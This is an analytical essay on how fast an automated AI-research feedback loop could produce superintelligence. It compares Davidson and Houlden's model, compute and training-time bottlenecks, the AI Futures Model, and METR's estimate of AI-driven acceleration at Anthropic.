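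Davidson and Houlden use human learning as a halfway mark to guess how much room software has left to improve. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸, matching human efficiency would allow a 10,000-fold improvement. They widen this estimate to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold.

Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible. For example, people spend only a small part of their lives studying anything relevant to AI research, and the brain sees very little data for its size. Adding up such shortcomings gives 4 to 14 further factors of ten. They cut the top figure to 10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. In total, software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. They treat each factor of ten as a year of progress, because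 effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year. They admit that such gains would be much larger than any on record.

In the model, every doubling of software lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit. At the median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, or less than two years' worth of progress. Davidson and Houlden warn that this straight-line decline could be badly wrong, because returns might stay high until software is very near its limit or drop long before.

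The exponent p, which replaces λ in the formula for doubling times, sets the penalty for parallel work. It accounts for both crowding among researchers and the need for inputs other than labour, such as chips for experiments. At p = 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23%, and it takes a thousand times as many researchers to make progress about eight times as fast.

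This penalty dampens both acceleration and deceleration. With p = 0.3 and a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 6.5 months at r = 2, 8.6 at r = 1.2, 10 at r = 1 and 15.4 at r = 0.7. Without the penalty, the same values of r gave a range of 3.3 to 53.5 months. With it, r still determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but has much less effect on how long the first ten doublings take.

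p is hard to estimate from historical data. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates gives r, but not how much of r comes from crowding and how much from ideas running out. An example from Chan and colleagues shows how much this matters. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace for training efficiency, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast.

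But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is the opposite of crowding. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, nine doublings take about 32 months, and progress ends up only about 70% faster. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues' example leaves out any jump in speed when automation arrives, which makes its estimate longer. Starting eight times as fast would cut the 32 months to four.

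### How much progress fits into a year?

Davidson and Houlden run their model many times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation), as Epoch AI did with Davidson's earlier model. For three of the inputs, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The distance to the limits is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 and 16 years.

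They report software improvements in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. They assume that software has supplied half of that progress and computing power the other half. With computing power fixed, all progress has to come from software, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software improvements, or 24 doublings.

| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
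|---|---|---|
| At least three years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years | about 20% | about 10% |

With every input at its median, the formula gives three years of progress in seven to eight months. The first doubling takes 11 days and the fastest takes eight to nine days, after which progress slows. If the initial eightfold speed-up continued without further acceleration, the same three years of progress would take nine months. Most of the time saved therefore comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop saves only another month or two.

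Changing the initial speed-up affects the result far more. In this model, doubling it halves the time the whole process takes. With the other inputs at their medians, three years of progress takes about two and a half years if the initial speed-up is 2, and less than two months if it is 32. Measuring how much AI labour speeds up research would therefore help improve estimates of T, as would measuring whether r is above 1.

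The value of r matters more for extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress can fit into one only if the limits to software are distant and r stays high most of the way to them. Davidson and Houlden think this is plausible but unlikely. They expect that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it is now, and could be more than ten times as fast. They rule out a thirtyfold speedup unless AI discovers a fundamentally different way to make progress.

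Much of the speed-up might also come before the starting point, as AI gradually takes over more of the research. In a version of the model where this gradual automation takes five years, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the rise to more generous inputs, since the simulation starts earlier and so begins with a median r of 1.7 and a median distance to the limits of 14 years.

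### Why years of progress are not a date

The 60% figure is based on the fastest year in each simulation, which may not be the first year after automation. It also measures progress in effective compute, and there is no agreed level of effective compute that counts as superintelligence. The figure is therefore not the chance of superintelligence within a year of automation, though it is easy to misread that way.

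Davidson and Houlden note that three years of progress separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Six years of progress would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI systems that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones that think at 120 times human speed. The gap between each of the new systems and the best human researcher would be about three times the gap between the best researcher and a typical one.

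They also roughly convert Kokotajlo and Lifland's milestones into years of progress. An AI superintelligent at AI research would be about six years of progress beyond their starting point, and one superintelligent at every cognitive task might be about ten years beyond it. If that is right, the relevant chance in the table is 20%, not 60%. Even the 20% is an upper limit on the chance of making that much progress in the first year with fixed computing power, because some simulations reach their top speed later.

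If AI research is automated before the company can run 30 fast copies of every researcher, T also includes the time needed to reach that number. In practice, companies would probably keep adding chips during the explosion, which would shorten T. Davidson's earlier view was that superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within a year of full automation. That is hard to reconcile with these results unless superintelligence is closer to three years of progress away than to ten, or growth in computing power makes up much of the difference.

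## What could stretch a software explosion from months to years?

In Davidson and Houlden's median case, three years of AI progress happen in seven or eight months. The equation behind that result lets software improve continuously, with no pause to train a new model. It treats a shortage of chips as a mild drag on parallel work. It also counts better software as more researchers, whether or not the AI has learned to do anything new. Each of these simplifications could make T too short.

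### Experiments need chips

A shortage of computing power could slow a software explosion, because testing ideas in AI research requires training models. The explosion would multiply the number of researchers without increasing the number of chips. The new researchers would be AI systems that also run on chips, leaving fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites.

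How much this matters depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure such things with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a cost-cutting firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The usual formula combines computing power for research, K, and research labour, L, into research effort, F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

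and γ is the weight of computing power. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Effort then approaches γ^(1/ρ) × K, a ceiling that only more chips can raise. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, the formula gives these multiples of the original effort:

| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
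| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

Under such a ceiling, progress eventually slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stops growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, a fixed team of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With σ above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r exceeds 1.

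Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies increased their use of it relative to labour by proportionally more than its relative price fell. That gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

The other version assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, as they would if people could not replace experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would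 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is strong evidence. The data contain only 27 observations, one per company per year, and don't directly measure computing power used for research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, then applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assume that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though the data are meant to show how companies respond when experiments become scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

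Other industries offer a rough guide to σ. Economists have estimated it at about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and Epoch AI has argued that a similar value would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also compare smaller workforces with larger ones, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey, eight AI researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues were as good as the best one.

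Davidson also points out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so effort doubles regardless of the value of σ.

This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments are useful, because the largest training runs become more capable at the same rate and the number of experiments near that level stays the same. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell, as training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. That is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against 0.8, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the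 missing experiments. Chan and colleagues leave the question open. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

Davidson's best guess is that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, those two values give similar results when labour increases tenfold but very different results when it increases 100,000-fold, so the shortage of chips would mainly affect the later part of an explosion. Davidson very tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

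Fixed hardware is a further obstacle if some algorithms help only in large training runs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a study that retrained older designs with and without later innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 to allow for this dependence on scale. If scale matters as much as the retraining study suggests, r should be cut much further, to well below 1.

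### Training a successor takes months

A training run for a leading model currently takes three months or more. Even if AI researchers think of a better design in an afternoon, they have to wait for the model that uses it.

Developers can shorten training runs by giving up some capability. They usually use a more efficient training method to make a smarter model with the same computing power, but they could instead train an equally smart model with half the computing power, in half the time. Davidson calculates the resulting delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast if no retraining is needed, and six times if it is, because one doubling is used to halve the training time. Retraining therefore makes the acceleration take about 20% longer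 but doesn't prevent it.

That estimate assumes that training runs get shorter as research gradually speeds up. If automation arrives suddenly, training runs will still be long when research is first fully automated. Davidson simulates this case with software progress starting at about ten times today's pace. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite in the equations, a stand-in for whatever limit it would really reach.

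| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row also assumes a faster start. Training time makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long. Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or developers can improve models without retraining them.

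Developers can already improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch, by training it further on new tasks, giving it better tools, or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues list repeated improvements of this kind as a possible way around long training runs, though they know of no direct evidence on how far this can go. There is also a limit to how much developers can shorten the runs. Davidson's calculation requires that they can divide the work among enough chips at once, but some training steps have to happen in sequence.

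### How many generations fit into a year?

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvements are.

A three-month loop allows four generations a year. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of its own capability. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first year, and passes three million three months later. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability stays finite. The standard continuous equation with the same starting rate reaches infinity after three months, when capability in the step-by-step version has only doubled.

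Infinite growth by a fixed date would require generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into six months. If they took 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, there would be no such date, because that sum grows without limit. With halving and a one-month minimum, the first year would contain nine generations.

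Ord thinks the self-improvement loop very likely has a minimum length. Some loops are extremely short, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it instructions and tools, but that program is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would soon run out unless other parts improved too. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades. Ord therefore describes a possible explosion in which growth accelerates while AI shortens the loop, continues at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop stops shrinking, and finally levels off.

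What matters in practice is how much each generation would have to improve. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, or 1.8-fold a quarter. To fit several years of that progress into one, each generation would need the following gain:

| Progress in one year | With three-month generations | With one-month generations |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' worth | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Ten years' worth | 316-fold | 6.8-fold |

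The 5.6-fold gain looks achievable in this model, because the median eightfold speed-up in software research gives about tenfold progress every three months even without further acceleration. A 316-fold gain in every generation is far harder to believe. A three-month loop therefore rules out few of the moderate forecasts but makes the most extreme ones much less likely.

Ord's result also makes an explosion harder to recognise as it happens. Growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months would be faster than exponential, yet the pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. An observer cannot tell from a few months of measurements whether growth will keep accelerating without assuming a particular formula.

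### More AI labour or more capable AI?

Tadepalli argues that treating more efficient AI simply as more researchers absurdly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

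Capability limits what efficiency can achieve. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour multiplies research effort by no more than

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. Capability without efficiency fails for a different reason, which is that the same chips have to cover more tasks and supply no more labour in total. An explosion therefore needs each doubling of cumulative research to produce more than one doubling of both efficiency and the limit set by capability.

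Tadepalli estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in computing power needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, combined with estimates from training. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling brings about 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. Excluding the part of this trend that comes from more computing power, the capability returns are 3.45.

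Both estimates are above 1 but very uncertain. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of cases, and only the capability return does in another 37%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations.

These simulations describe the approach to month zero better than what follows, because some tasks always remain for people in Tadepalli's model. The model also leaves out experiments, and it treats AI that surpasses the best researchers at a task as merely more efficient. Still, an efficiency return of 1.07 would matter after full automation too. With no penalty for parallel work, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before, so nearly all the speed would have to come from the initial jump in research labour. If the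 first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take about eight months.

Efficiency may also improve unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes that each use half the total compute. Cutting one process's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and the growth spurt then ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the current feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That is a much larger shortfall than in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which has 9% against a required 15%. Both estimates use data from a period when people still did much of the research, so they bear more on when an explosion might begin than on how long it would last.

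Even an AI that is superhuman at AI research might be mediocre at most other things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet contains a huge amount of code, but for other jobs it mostly contains descriptions of the work, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. Simulations may not help either, because nobody can simulate customers whose preferences only become visible when a product goes on sale. An AI confined to a data centre would improve its scores on tests that no longer measure real ability. On this view, superintelligence can't arrive until AI has spread through the economy.

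Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that a method of learning transfers well to new tasks, even though a trained model does so poorly. For example, the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go, although a model trained on chess cannot play Go. Automated researchers could look for a method that learns from as few examples as people do, test it on very different digital tasks, and then apply it to real jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

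Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow a software explosion. Once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer learn by copying them, and it won't have millions of human-written explanations of the new techniques it invents, as it did for the old ones. But these problems make every step harder by roughly the same proportion, so later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. Forethought would be surprised if they more than doubled the explosion's length. It expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion, though firms might refuse to share their data.

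The disagreement is about whether researchers can recognise a good general learning method without trying it on the problems it is meant to solve. Forethought's examples make this plausible, but AlphaZero had exact rules and clear outcomes, which Reed thinks most real work lacks. Reed's case is much weaker for cyberattack, where AI can practise on computers and get quick feedback on what works. Decisive capability might therefore arrive as quickly as the software explosion allows, even if superintelligence at everything took years longer.

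### How far could the durations move?

The median case of seven to eight months for three years of progress gives a common starting point.

A hard limit on experiments would lengthen the explosion most. If research effort stopped growing after the initial eightfold speed-up, each doubling of software would take 2^β times as long as the last. At Davidson and Houlden's medians, β is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25, so each doubling would take 19% longer. The first would still take 11 days, but the 24 doublings needed for three years of progress at today's pace would take about ten years. In practice, companies would keep buying chips. If research inputs kept growing as they do now, progress should be at least as fast as today's, so three years of progress should take no more than about three years.

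Applying the other estimates to the same median case is crude, but it shows their relative size.

| Constraint | If it is mild | If it is severe |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Little change | About 3 years with more chips, 10 without |
| Training time | About 9 months | About 2 years |
| Data for AI research | Little change | About 15 months |

These delays overlap, so we can't simply multiply them. Severe delays from both training and data would stretch the explosion to almost four years. Progress would then be slower than it is today, which is hard to believe while companies keep adding chips.

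Superintelligence at every cognitive task may require ten years' worth of progress, which leaves more room for delay. If each three-month generation brought a tenfold gain, that progress would take two and a half years. A three-month minimum for each generation would remove most of the 20% chance of making that much progress in one year. If Reed is right, even two and a half years is too short for general superintelligence, because its arrival would depend on how quickly businesses adopt AI and share their data. Adoption on that scale would also give economic growth more time to rise before T ended.

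## How long do milestone forecasts allow between automated research and superintelligence?

In their *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the kinds of AI that would have to appear between automated coding and superintelligence, then estimated how long each would take to follow the one before. They did not start from an equation for software efficiency. Their forecast set the timing for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027 that was published in April 2025. The scenario fits the whole takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, into 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

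### How AI 2027 fits decades of research into a year

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long the existing human workforce would take to cross it without AI. They also guessed how much AI would speed up the research at the start of the gap and at the end, then ran a simulation in which the speed-up climbed from one value to the other. Suppose people alone would need H years, and the speed-up rises from m₀ to m₁ by equal percentages for equal steps of progress. Crossing the gap then takes

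H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀) years

In an invented example, people would need six years to get from one milestone to the next. AI makes research four times as fast at the start of this gap and 16 times as fast at the end, so crossing it takes about ten months. The next gap would take people 25 years, but it takes only seven months if the speed-up rises from 16 to 200 along the way. Together, 31 years of human research fit into less than a year and a half. In actual forecasts, every such input is a judgement about systems that did not exist when the forecasters made it.

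The longer gaps also depended on a single early guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They used that time to calculate r, the returns to software research, and then used r to estimate some of the later human-only times. The AI Futures Project has since described this value of r as a crude estimate. With median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so if the first took three months, all later doublings together would take seven more months.

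The scenario's takeoff year is longer than its T, because it starts with automated coding, before month zero.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and in July they raised that figure to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. But people still did most of the research in 2025, so that year's pace is weak evidence of how long the period after month zero will last.

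### Why the newer model depends on research taste

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the list of gaps with one continuous simulation of a leading AI company, starting with coding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can reliably complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The model extends the trend in time horizons to the point where the forecasters guess AI could replace all of a company's coders. It also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's own contribution to the research.

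Because nobody knows how long that horizon has to be, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added company revenue and coding uplift as alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Coding uplift, the measure they prefer, is how much AI speeds up the company's programmers.

Once AI does the coding, the simulation next models its research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. When AI matches the taste of the best human researcher, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. This point is month zero, and from then on the AI improves itself without human help.

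Taste matters so much in the model because chips for experiments are scarce. Better coding therefore helps less and less, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. Whether better taste can sustain an explosion depends on how much more value top researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

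In the median case, if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. If the first takes three months, five doublings take 22 months, compared with eight months under the settings of AI 2027. In 38% of runs, however, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The forecasters attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves, which they based on how fast AI has moved through the human range on a variety of measures.

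The full simulation also includes growth in computing power, so takeoff is faster than these ratios suggest. It also produces fewer extremely slow takeoffs than AI 2027's method did, because new chips can rescue an explosion that would otherwise fizzle out. Eli Lifland's results run from the automated coder to superintelligence:

| Duration | Model with Lifland's settings | After Lifland's judgement |
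|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the probabilities partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Those effects take longer than software improvements, so they add more to the three-year figure than to the one-year figure. A company with vast amounts of research labour could also switch to projects that need fewer experiments.

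These percentages are minimums for T, because month zero comes after the automated coder. Some takeoffs that exceed the table's one-year limit would still have a T under a year, because the rest of the time went to automating taste.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data, and the forecasters call the rest intuitive guesses. The model's date for general superintelligence depends on how skill at AI research converts into skill at everything else, which the forecasters estimate only very roughly. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better measurements of the inputs.

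### What happens without research taste?

In February 2026 the METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, objects to the larger model's reliance on time horizons. One setting controls whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last, and changing it could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa leaves the horizon out and adds computing power and partial automation to the feedback equation for software:

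dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

where L is now human labour only, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help, while S and β mean the same as before. People work only on tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 90% of tasks, each remaining task therefore gets ten times as much human labour. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

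Kwa's model gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation. It never reaches month zero as strictly defined, and Kwa offers it as a forecast of dates, not of takeoff. The model still shows how much a short T depends on taste. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much labour, but Kwa's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automation makes software progress only 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Software in the model improves very quickly without an explosion. Research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, but growth in computing power contributes more to that than growth in labour.

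Kwa deliberately made these assumptions conservative and accepts that superhuman taste could produce a faster takeoff. The two models therefore differ less on present trends than on whether AI can keep getting better at choosing experiments after it surpasses the best human researchers, a question on which no one has data.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

Some evidence now exists on how much AI is speeding up research before month zero. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They examined internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024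 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

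The evidence for a lasting acceleration also depends on internal models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the public models alone. That explanation fails when the internal models are included.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is still confident that faster growth in training compute does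 not explain the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Fitting the AI Futures Model to METR's estimate

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of a 90% increase to AI gives about the same number. On this measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

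Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the AI Futures Model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%. The forecasters kept the model and its ranges of inputs, but discarded simulated runs that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. In the median case, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

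The forecasters then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the predicted dates later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had been rising more steeply than a path from 1.2 in May, so the second condition favours runs with slower growth.

They also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
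| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Most also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

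All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. That is a large change from earlier in the year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder, a less demanding milestone, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group now also gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert AI, which could automate all white-collar work and precedes superintelligence in their model, will arrive before 2028.

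They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also tried to find out why their model had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. This is a serious problem for the filtered forecast, because filtering can find the combinations of inputs that fit the new evidence but can't repair a mistake in the equations. A run may match today's speed for the wrong reason and then give a bad forecast of what follows. The risk is considerable because so few runs pass the test.

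Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction of the change is justified but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

To double the overall pace, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If software and training compute each normally supply half of progress and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on both research labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the required speed-up. Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.

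Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes each researcher ten times as fast. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a 12-fold speed-up.

Kwa's equation also implies that AI would have to do 78% of research tasks to make software progress 1.7 times as fast, even with the highest α in Kwa's range. Kwa assumed a share of 25–50% in January 2026. Either automation has spread much faster than Kwa expected, labour matters more than it does in the equation, or something other than AI labour has caused much of the acceleration.

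*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) favours the last explanation. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of staff or 30% of the team's computing power to use current AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. This figure understates the benefit of having AI at all, because GPT-5.2 is already a capable model. But the comparison covers much of the period in which Anthropic's progress accelerated, and 1.3 is far below ten.

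Extra chips for experiments could make up some of the difference. METR found that training compute had not grown unusually fast, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Companies have an incentive to provide more of it because more productive researchers can make better use of chips. If this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic added chips in proportion to AI's contribution, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. The calculation infers the added chips from Anthropic's incentives rather than from measurements, and Anthropic could resolve the question by releasing its figures.

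*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those the companies measured. This gap makes it harder to believe that AI is about to replace researchers entirely. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, because AI can accelerate research without handling very long projects by itself.

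### Does an earlier start mean a shorter T?

If automated AI research and superintelligence both arrive two years earlier than expected, the gap between them (T) stays the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore considers timing separately from later progress, and takes METR's findings as strong evidence for an earlier start but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research.

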